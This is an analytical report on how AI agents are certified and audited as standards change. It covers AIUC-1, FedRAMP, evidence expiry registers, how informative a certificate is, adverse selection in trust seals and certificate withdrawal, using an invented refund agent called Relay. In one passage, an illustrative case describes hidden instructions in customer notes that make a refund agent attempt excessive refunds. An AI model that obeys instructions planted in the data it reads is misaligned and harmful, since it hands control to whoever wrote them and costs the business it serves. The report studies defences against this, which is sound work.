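The formula assumes that failures are independent, that nobody repairs anything and that the first audit was correct. But some providers are more careful than others. If half of them never broke a requirement and the other half did so in 10% of updates, the average failure rate would still be 5%, but 77% of systems would still comply after six updates instead of 74%. If the first audit had a 10% chance of missing a failure that then persisted, Relay's 38% would fall to about 35%.

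Repairs matter most. If a complete retest every quarter found every failure and Norvale fixed them all immediately, only changes since the last retest could make Relay fail the current edition. In the starting case, Relay's chance of meeting that edition would then never fall below about 79%. Real retests cover only some requirements and miss some failures, so the benefit would be smaller.

### Checking each kind of claim at its own pace

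The three methods suit different claims, so a scheme can combine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes reassessing each claim about a leading AI developer as often as the claim's subject changes. An auditor would examine slow-changing matters such as governance, safety culture and incident response once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as the system's settings and behaviour, and raise an alert when they departed from what the auditor had certified.

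For Relay, this would mean examining the breach plan yearly, reviewing the new model in April and testing refunds daily. The tests would reveal the supplier's change in about nine days, and a person would still read the breach plan, which no metric covers. Besides how quickly a claim changes, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much it affects risk and how uncertain it is, so a rarely changed refund limit might be worth testing often if a failure would be expensive.

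Under the proposed "live certification", each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, along with criteria for what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would lose its full status until somebody reviewed it. Developers would warn auditors about upcoming changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

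Deciding in advance what counts as material is hard. Financial auditors have established thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in capability, for example, should trigger recertification. For Relay, the scheme would have to specify beforehand whether a rise in wrongly granted refunds from 2% to 5% is enough.

The proposal also covers far more than one agent. A developer may run many versions of a model, with different filters or tools for different customers, and use a riskier version internally. An auditor could correctly approve the public product and still misjudge the company. Norvale has a simpler form of this problem if it sells Relay to several shops with different settings, because tests of Kestrel Home's copy may not apply to the others.

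### Giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register, which tracks validity in more detail by giving each test result its own record. The record lists the claim the result supports, the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, a review date, any firm expiry date and the events that would invalidate the result. Permission to operate a system cannot outlast the firm expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

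Each record also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how important each one is. When a component changes, the register's response depends on the component's importance and the size of the change.

| Size of the change | If the component is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review the evidence | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Minor | Repeat the test | Review the evidence | Do nothing |
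| Major | Treat the evidence as invalid | Repeat the test | Review the evidence |

A review requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence awaiting a retest can support existing use until a deadline, but it cannot justify giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supports becomes unresolved. A record with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a provider gains little by leaving the list blank.

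Srivastava's invented example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds. In the first round of tests, hidden instructions in customer notes made the agent attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 cases. No excessive refund went through in 25 forced attempts, but so few attempts could not rule out a failure rate as high as 13.7%, above the 10% limit. The company then added an independent check on the server. A separate team made 60 forced attempts, all of which failed, lowering the upper bound to 6%. Srivastava's rules still allowed only a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets, because there was no evidence from real use.

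A major change to the model then invalidates one of the agent's four evidence records, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and leaves the fourth unchanged. The invalid record supports the claim that the server blocks excessive refunds whatever the model does. If that claim is true, a new model should not affect it. The record becomes invalid because Srivastava assumes that this evidence depends critically on the model. An auditor who treated the refund check as ordinary code, as in Relay's delta audit, would keep the evidence. The register's accuracy therefore depends on whether people enter the right dependencies.

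People also have to decide whether a change is a patch, minor or major, so they can mislabel it, just as they can with FedRAMP's categories. Srivastava does not model how patches accumulate, but he advises organisations to limit cumulative change. Without such a limit, Norvale could rewrite Relay's whole prompt in twenty patches and never trigger a retest.

The register cannot respond to a change that nobody reports, but expiry dates limit how long such a change can go unnoticed. If the refund results from Relay's audit on 3 August were valid for 90 days, Norvale would have to repeat the tests by 1 November, even if it did not know about the supplier's change.

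Short validity periods can require a lot of testing when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Repeating those 2,995 tests every quarter would take almost 12,000 tests a year.

Srivastava suggests different schedules for different risks. The strictest applies to serious potential harms with weak controls, outdated evidence or slow detection. It consists of daily automated checks, weekly human review, monthly safeguard tests and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For the lowest risks, the automated checks are monthly and everything else is yearly. He describes these intervals as illustrative defaults.

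### What schemes already do and what remains a proposal

AIUC-1 and FedRAMP's 20x path already check different claims at different intervals. AIUC-1 has a yearly audit and, according to Schellman, quarterly behaviour tests.

FedRAMP also limits the age of evidence. According to Agency, a company that sells compliance services, an assessment must have finished no more than three months before the provider applies for certification. An assessor can refresh an older assessment by reviewing what has changed, unless it is more than nine months old. Under this rule, tests of Relay that finished in late January could support an application until late April, or until late October with a review of the changes. The limit applies to the whole assessment, whereas Srivastava would set a separate limit for each result.

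Live records are harder to maintain than age limits. FedRAMP considered making Rev5 providers add significant changes to their certification documents within 30 days. After public comments, it planned to require this only twice a year for providers in the highest class. An agency that reads only those documents could therefore miss a change for about six months, even if the provider announced it in a separate notice.

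Certificates that automatically lose their status after a material change have so far only been proposed for leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues include them in the third of their four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they considered that level very difficult to achieve. Some of the contributors proposing more auditing are employed by AIUC and UL Solutions, which sell certification.

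Software that identifies exactly which parts of a certificate a change affects also needs more testing. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls for "incremental certification", in which a change to one module reopens only the safety arguments that depend on it. The researchers, who work at the German institute fortiss, have tools that trace the effects of design changes in civilian systems, but they plan to demonstrate incremental certification for defence systems between 2027 and 2029.

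Srivastava's register is at an earlier stage. He has released a script that reproduces the calculations in his invented example, but nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. One of his seven untested hypotheses is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost.

### How long audits take and what they cost

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) and Limebear both say an AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks, but Fin notes that AIUC also quotes five to ten weeks. The applicant spends part of that time finding and fixing gaps, with AIUC's help, before the technical tests and the audit.

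A company that has already fixed its gaps may need less time for a repeat assessment, so the six weeks assumed for Relay could be too long. If repeat assessments took three weeks, ordering one after every known change would leave the pinned claim out of date for 258 days instead of 330.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a first audit stage of one or two days, mostly spent reviewing documents. The second stage typically follows 4 to 12 weeks later and tests whether the management system works in practice. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat the first stage.

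FedRAMP's published times cover only the government's handling of a finished application, so they are not comparable with AIUC-1's four to eight weeks. GSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, announced that authorisation times had fallen from an average of more than a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP (2025) described a typical review time of under five weeks, which excludes the provider's preparation and the outside assessment.

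Cost figures vary much more. In January 2024, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that estimates for a FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and providers calculated costs differently. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) describes a survey in which 13 providers reported spending $12.4 million in total on their initial authorisations. The average was about $950,000, but individual costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

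Brundage and colleagues give rough estimates for auditing leading AI developers and describe their uncertainty as very high. At higher audit levels, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the developer's own statements.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible, with early pilots completed |
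| 2: moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

These estimates are for whole companies or highly capable systems, so they are a poor guide to the price of auditing Relay. The FedRAMP figures cover only initial authorisations, not later changes. A provider choosing between eleven delta audits and a year of automated checks would therefore need quotes.

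Better public data on costs may not arrive soon. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making providers and assessors report what assessments cost. It dropped the plan a month later but may reconsider (*Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026). A week after that, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would not collect or publish assessors' prices.

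## What a certificate tells regulators and buyers when the standard keeps changing

A certificate is informative to the extent that it should change what someone relying on it believes about a system. Suppose a shop called Kestrel Home is choosing an AI customer-service agent and thinks that half of those on the market are sound, meaning that they would treat its customers acceptably. If 100 agents apply for certification, 50 of them sound, an audit that passes 90% of the sound agents and 20% of the unsound ones will certify 45 sound agents and 10 unsound ones. Since 45 of the 55 certified agents are sound, a certificate should raise the shop's confidence that an agent is sound from 50% to 82%.

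The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If b is the shop's initial belief that an agent is sound, s is the share of sound agents that pass, and u is the share of unsound agents that pass, then

belief after seeing a certificate = sb / [sb + u(1 − b)]

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses this rule to show that a trust seal is evidence of a website's trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to receive it than untrustworthy ones. If both are equally likely to receive it, the seal should not change a visitor's belief. If untrustworthy sites are more likely to receive it, the seal should make a visitor trust the site less.

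A new edition of a standard can change the pass rates for both sound and unsound agents. Auditors who have to learn new tests every few months may hurry, and if they pass 45% of unsound agents, a certificate raises the shop's belief that an agent is sound only to 67%. But the new tests may also be better at separating sound agents from unsound ones. If an edition passes 70% of sound agents and 10% of unsound ones, a certificate raises that belief to 88%.

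| Invented case | Sound agents that pass | Unsound agents that pass | Chance that a certified agent is sound | Chance that a rejected agent is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful audit | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Hurried audit | 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |
| Sharper edition | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

The sharper edition rejects 15 sound agents instead of 5. A failed audit is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is unsound, and a shop that bought only certified agents would miss more good ones. The shop's prior confidence matters too. If it were already 90% confident in Norvale's agent Relay, a certificate would raise that to 98% after a careful audit and 95% after a hurried one, so audit quality would make little difference to its decision.

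### The arguments over frequent revision

FedRAMP made a practical case for stability when it promised cloud providers one ruleset until the end of 2028. Frequent revision can also make certificates less informative. Kestrel Home cannot easily compare an agent certified to edition 2026-1 with another certified to 2026-3, because the second agent passed tests that the first never took.

Many buyers will not know that the editions differ. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. The headline names the standard but not the edition. If half of all applicants had the sharper edition in the table and half had a hurried audit, a buyer who saw only the word "certified" should have 74% confidence in every certified agent. Providers that passed the harder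 test would get less credit than they had earned, and the others would get more, so providers would have less reason to choose the harder test.

Applicants could choose the easier edition, or try again when a new one appears. If an unsound agent has a 20% chance of passing each of two editions, and the results are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting a certificate in two attempts. A sound agent's chance rises only from 90% to 99%. Kestrel Home's confidence that a certified agent is sound should then fall from 82% to 73%. A scheme can limit this effect by making every new applicant use the latest edition and by publishing failed attempts.

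When a firm gets certified matters even if the standard stays the same. In a 2018 model by the economists Iván Marinovic, Andrzej Skrzypacz and Felipe Varas, firms decide when to pay to certify a quality that changes over time. The firms tend to certify too often because buyers treat the lack of a recent certificate as bad news. Quarterly editions of a standard could make this worse if buyers came to expect a new certificate after each one, even when nothing important had changed.

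Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that a certification earns credibility over several cycles, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. Zeltser is writing about new schemes in general, but when a standard changes every quarter, people have less time to learn each edition.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes in the threat environment and newly identified capabilities among the events that should trigger a targeted reassessment. Brecker and colleagues similarly object to fixed validity periods because a system can fail without anyone altering it.

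A single new attack can make a static standard much less informative. If one in five of the previously sound agents among the 55 that passed the careful audit cannot resist the attack, only 36 of the 55 are still sound. The chance that a certified agent is sound falls from 82% to 65%, although nobody has changed an agent or the standard.

If a new edition tests for the attack and all 100 agents apply again, a careful audit certifies 36 of the 40 sound agents and 12 of the 60 unsound ones, which brings confidence back up to 75%. A hurried audit certifies 36 sound agents and 27 unsound ones, and confidence falls to 57%, which is worse than keeping the old edition. The new edition helps only if auditors certify fewer than about 32% of unsound agents.

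This calculation assumes that providers do nothing to prepare. If the new edition led every newly vulnerable provider to fix its agent before the audit, confidence would return to 82% with careful auditors and reach 67% with hurried ones. Even a hurried audit would then give slightly more confidence than the old certificates. The case for revision is therefore stronger when a new edition makes providers repair something than when it mostly rewords requirements and takes up auditors' time.

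### What happened to the EU's energy label

In the mid-1990s, the EU introduced an energy-efficiency label that graded appliances from A to G. As appliances improved, many reached the top class, and shoppers could no longer use the label to tell them apart. EU negotiators agreed to add three classes above A, called A+, A++ and A+++. Environmental and consumer groups preferred to keep the seven letters and update the requirements for each.

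*Disimproving the European Energy Label's value for consumers?* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2010) compared the two designs in a survey about televisions that produced 2,244 observations. Half of the consumers saw the existing A–G label, and the other half saw the label with the added classes in an otherwise identical survey. The A–G label had more influence on people's choices, and those who saw the added classes gave less weight to energy efficiency. Their journal article, *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2012), concluded that the revision undermined the label's ability to inform buyers.

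The two surveys differed only in the label's design, so the experiment isolates the effect of that design. However, it recorded what German consumers said they would choose, not what they bought.

The EU announced in March 2019 that it would return to a plain A–G scale, and retailers had 15 working days in March 2021 to replace the old labels. According to slides by Boening (2024), the plus classes had always looked like a temporary fix, and the label had become less effective because so many products had reached them, especially A++. The slides also cite research suggesting that strict labels encourage manufacturers to innovate.

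The label became less informative when the EU left the scale unchanged, and apparently even less informative when the EU added new classes above the existing ones. This counts against both a static standard and a confusing revision. Writers of AI standards could raise the requirements for a familiar certificate instead of adding a "certified plus" level, and could state clearly when the change takes effect.

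The quick changeover would be harder to copy for AI systems. A retailer can replace a sticker in minutes, but an auditor may need weeks to examine an AI agent, so certificates to several editions of the standard would be in use at once. Companies buying software have more time to read the details than someone comparing televisions in a shop, though the word "certified" may mislead them in much the same way.

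Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, deals with overlapping editions of its tests by dating its star ratings. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005 and no stars in 2017, although it was still largely the same car. By then, Euro NCAP had made its tests more demanding and begun to reward newer safety technology. A buyer who sees the dates can tell that the two ratings are based on different tests. Dates on AI certificates would help buyers in the same way, but a date alone would not show what changed, and an AI agent may itself have changed far more than the Punto did.

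### Which companies seek a certificate

The pass rate depends partly on who applies. If careless companies have the most to gain from looking trustworthy, they may apply more often than careful ones, an effect economists call adverse selection.

Edelman compared sites with and without trust seals among about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software filled in sites' email forms, installed the programs they offered, and recorded the resulting spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 94.6% were trustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 97.5% of sites without the seal. By Bayes' rule, Edelman's counts imply that a visitor who thought a site was 50% likely to be trustworthy should have lowered that estimate to 31% after seeing the seal.

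TRUSTe's members often ran complex sites, so SiteAdvisor had more opportunities to find problems. But the seal was still associated with less trustworthy sites when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms, and when he controlled for popularity and type of site.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, writing that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows whether the 12% were the untrustworthy applicants. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe did not promise to prevent, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

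The seal's membership also appears to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less respectable companies then benefited from it because users were slow to notice the change. These historical figures are less certain than the main comparison, because they are based on how past members' sites behaved later.

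BBBOnLine, a rival seal, examined applicants more closely, and 284 of its 287 certified sites were trustworthy. With only three untrustworthy sites, the advantage of its certified sites over uncertified ones could easily be due to chance. Its checks were also slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It reported only 631 certificates in total and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

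Edelman did not study how often the certifiers revised their requirements, so the results cannot settle the argument over frequent revisions. They do show that a certificate can become misleading because of who applies for it and how little the certifier checks. AIUC-1 involves outside audits and technical tests, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. AIUC-1 therefore has a better chance of keeping out careless applicants, but buyers will not learn much about companies certified later from the good behaviour of early holders.

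### Hurried audits

Commercial pressure can speed up SOC 2 audits even without a new edition of the standard. Accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describe software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. Some vendors refer customers to small audit firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo.

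O'Brien and the other accountants compete with these cheaper firms, so they have a reason to criticise them. But AICPA, the US accountants' institute, has also changed how it checks audit firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that if a firm uses identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, its work does not meet professional standards. A reviewer who suspects this will often compare about five engagements led by different partners, because a copied report can look reasonable on its own.

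Contracts between auditors and software vendors can add to the pressure. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if an arrangement limits the auditor's freedom to set the scope and timing, gather evidence or report deficiencies.

A stable standard would not remove these pressures, which come from prices and marketing. A fast-changing one could add to them, because a firm would have to update its tests and train its staff every quarter while competing on price. AIUC-1's auditors are also still new to the role. Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited assessor only in November. As Zeltser points out, AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on certification bodies accredited by someone other than the standard's publisher.

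AIUC-1 does not define "agent", so the vendor, which also chooses its auditor, decides what counts as the agent. A vendor could therefore get a valid certificate for a simple version of its agent and sell customers a version with more tools. Frequent updates to the standard would not fix this unless one of them required the certificate to describe the agent's boundaries.

### Why certifiers rarely withdraw certificates

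A certifier can restore some of a certificate's value by withdrawing it from systems that no longer meet the requirements. After the new attack, 36 of the 55 certified agents in the earlier example were sound. If the certifier found ten of the 19 unsound agents and withdrew their certificates, the share of certified agents that are sound would rise from 65% to 80%.

Certifiers often have little reason to withdraw an unsound agent's certificate. Imagine that Relay's certificate brings the certifier €30,000 a year, and that leaving an unsound agent certified carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit or scandal costing the certifier €1 million. The expected loss is €20,000, so withdrawing the certificate would cost more than keeping it. Withdrawal might also discourage other companies from applying.

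TRUSTe reported only two revocations in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members and, according to Edelman, did not find that any complaint required a revocation, an on-site audit or a change to a site's practices. Yet by Edelman's measure, about 53 of its members were untrustworthy in January 2006. Some complaints were probably unfounded, but it is hard to believe that none required action.

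Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly certify untrustworthy companies, and having regulators collect or publish complaints. In the invented example, liability that raised the cost of a failure from €1 million to €2 million would raise the expected loss to €40,000, making withdrawal the cheaper choice. Publishing complaints would instead make it more likely that someone noticed a failure to act.

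AIUC's insurance business is meant to create a similar incentive, because AIUC would bear some of the losses caused by an unsound agent. This works only for agents AIUC insures and losses the policy covers. The audit firm that gathers the evidence does not bear those losses, so it still has a reason to keep its client happy.

The AI Act gives certifiers less discretion. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 44(3) requires the body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets (European Commission, *Article 44*). The body must respond proportionately and give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal.

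These steps protect a provider from losing its certificate over a small or mistaken finding. They also allow delay, since Article 44 does not specify how long the deadline may be. Suspension suits a problem the provider can probably fix, while withdrawal suits one it can't or won't fix. A restriction might let Relay keep answering questions but bar it from issuing refunds.

A new edition of a harmonised standard does not by itself trigger any of these measures, because the certificate is for the Act's own requirements. The notified body has no duty to act until it finds a failure to meet them, and a body that depends on the provider's fees may not look very hard.

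### Regulators, buyers and insurers need different things

Regulators need a fixed legal reference point. A company accused of breaking a rule must be able to find out which text applied at the time, and an authority must be able to prove what that text required. Frequent revision does little harm here if every certificate, law and contract identifies the edition. An old edition can remain legally valid even after it has become a poor test of resistance to current attacks.

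Regulators can still rely too heavily on certificates. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private trust seals, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman later argued that the commission might reconsider, given how some of the certified sites behaved. An authority that uses AI certificates to decide whom to inspect should therefore also inspect a random sample of certified systems. Otherwise it may never discover that a certificate no longer separates good systems from bad ones.

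Buyers need to compare products, so they benefit when every supplier uses the same edition. Patel describes how the US branch of Common Criteria made its certificates easier to compare. It abandoned graded assurance levels and now requires every product in a category to meet the same protection profile, with no additions or omissions. A buyer can then compare two firewalls if both met the same version of the profile.

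AIUC-1 could offer a similar comparison by publishing one common set of results for each edition. If Kestrel Home knew that Relay and a rival had both passed the refund tests in edition 2026-3, it could compare them on refunds even if Relay was first certified against edition 2026-1. Comparing their privacy or accuracy results would be less useful if those results came from different editions, so the shop would need to know which edition was used for each group of tests.

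Insurers want to know how much a certificate lowers the losses they should expect. Suppose a sound agent causes €5,000 of insured losses a year and an unsound one causes €50,000. If half of all agents are sound, the insurer should expect to pay an average of €27,500 per agent. The expected loss falls to about €13,000 for an agent certified after a careful audit, but only to €20,000 for one certified after a hurried audit. An insurer that gave every certified agent the same discount would charge too little for those certified after hurried audits and attract more of them.

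Frequent new editions of a standard make it harder for insurers to estimate risk from past incidents. If 100 agents were certified to each quarterly edition and 3% had a serious incident in a year, an insurer would see only about three incidents per edition. It would have to combine data from several editions to estimate the risk, even though the requirements had changed. Keeping some core tests the same would make the data easier to combine.

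An insurer also needs more than the certificate. AIUC recommends that financial institutions document how many kinds of financial action an agent can take, the value and speed of its transactions, the records it can access, and how long people need to detect and reverse a mistake. These details could matter more than the certificate. An agent that can issue one €100 refund a day exposes an insurer to much smaller losses than one that can issue thousands an hour, even if both passed the same audit.

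### Testing whether certificates predict incidents

The most useful evidence would compare incidents in similar certified and uncertified systems. Zeltser's review of AIUC-1 gives no incident rates for certified agents, and neither does the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announcement that certified providers can advertise AIUC-1 in its public register. AIUC-1 has existed only since July 2025, so there has been little time to collect such data. For ISO/IEC 42001, the comparison would also have to link a company's management system to incidents involving particular products.

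If 5% of uncertified agents and 3% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need to study about 1,500 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need far more to compare one edition of the standard with the next.

The two groups would also differ in other ways. Companies that pay for certification may already be more careful, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. Or they may seek it because their agents handle money or medical records, which would make it look less effective. A certified company might also detect and report more incidents because its monitoring is better. The researchers should therefore compare agents with similar tasks, permissions and numbers of users, and look for incidents in records the companies do not control, such as customer complaints and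 insurance claims.

A less expensive test would compare companies that narrowly passed an audit with companies that narrowly failed. The two groups should be fairly similar apart from the result, so a difference in later incidents would be easier to attribute to certification. Researchers would need access to failed audits, though, and companies that fail usually fix the problems and apply again.

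Such studies require comparable incident records. AIUC proposes a common classification covering the source of the failure, the harm, how it was discovered and the control that prevented or limited the loss. It would include near misses, which are more common than serious incidents and so provide evidence sooner. If auditors' records used the same categories, researchers could check whether agents that passed the refund tests made fewer improper refunds.

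Evidence from other fields gives little reason to assume that certification reduces risk. Sites with TRUSTe's seal tended to behave slightly worse than sites without it. The study of Common Criteria products found almost no correlation between their assurance level and their number of known flaws. Neither result applies directly to AI agents, but both are reasons for a buyer to ask a certification scheme for incident data before treating its certificate as evidence of a measured reduction in risk.

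### How a change in status reaches a buyer

Withdrawing a certificate helps Kestrel Home only if the shop finds out. A PDF its purchasing team saved in February will look just as valid after a suspension in September. The team can check the current status in a public register, but if it checks once a quarter, it will learn of a suspension about six weeks late on average, so important customers also need an automatic alert.

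In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began letting some AIUC-1 holders display the certification in its STAR Registry, a public list of companies' security and privacy assessments. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Only organisations already listed there can add the AIUC-1 "AI Agent Trustmark", and they have to contact the alliance to do so. A company without the mark may therefore still hold the certificate.

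The registry lists organisations, whereas AIUC-1 certifies agents, so a buyer could see the mark beside a company's name and assume it covers an agent nobody examined. The announcement does not specify how quickly the alliance will remove the mark after a suspension, or whether the listing will show the agent's version, the edition of the standard or the result of the latest retest. The alliance both contributes to AIUC-1 and lists its holders, so it has an interest in the certificate's success.

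A useful register entry would separate the status from the evidence. After Relay's delta audit in early August, for example, it could look like this:

| Field | Relay's entry on 4 August 2026 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Certificate status | Active since 2 February; expires 1 February 2027 |
| System covered | Relay with the refund approval step; exact version and settings attached |
| Behaviour tests affected by the latest change | Repeated in July and August against edition 2026-3 |
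| Plan for handling a security breach | Examined in January against edition 2026-1 |
| Restrictions and unresolved findings | None |
| Next check | Edition 2026-4, after publication on 1 October |

The entry should also keep its history. Suppose the certifier suspended Relay's certificate on 15 September and restored it on 29 September. Without that history, a buyer who looked in October would not see the suspension. An insurer investigating a claim from 20 September would need that record.

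AIUC recommends that financial institutions keep similar records of their own AI systems. Besides the edition and test dates, these would include unresolved findings, monitoring duties and a named person responsible. AIUC suggests marking each system as approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. The "due for reassessment" status is useful because a buyer can see from it that the evidence needs attention before anyone has found a failure. AIUC would let institutions decide whether to make the records machine-readable.

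*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter, machine-readable certificate for high-risk AI. The certificate would list the deployment, its permitted use, the policy version applied, any conditions, the expiry date and the revocation status. A digital signature and a hash would link it to the evidence. A hospital's software could then block a diagnostic system from starting if its certificate had expired or did not permit diagnostic use.

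Software that checks the register could stop a revoked certificate from circulating for months, but someone would still have to decide to revoke it. The software would also need a rule for new editions of the standard, so the register would have to publish each transition deadline in machine-readable form, alongside the edition number.

Saparning's system would also use evidence and standardised tests to score qualities such as "alignment" and "externality" from 0 to 100, and compare the scores with a threshold. A precise number can hide disagreement about what it measures. For Relay, a buyer would learn more from the date and result of an improper-refund test than from an alignment score of 84.

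AICPA's arrangement with AIUC will make clear labels more important. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reports that the two organisations have launched a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 covers a company's general controls over customer data and AIUC-1 covers how a particular agent behaves, so the combination could give buyers a fuller picture.

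The two parts provide different kinds of assurance. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, emphasises that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. It gives customers enough detail to assess the controls, and only specified readers with suitable knowledge may use it. A company could advertise the joint offering with a badge, but much of the useful information is in a report that most people cannot see. Kestrel Home should ask for that report and check whether it covers the service that runs Relay.

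AIUC-1 and SOC 2 also change on different schedules. AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft. A combined assessment in early 2027 might therefore use a new edition of AIUC-1 with the existing SOC 2 criteria, and the next year's assessment might use new versions of both. The badge could look the same in both years, so each badge should link to a page that lists the version of each set of requirements and the dates of the evidence.
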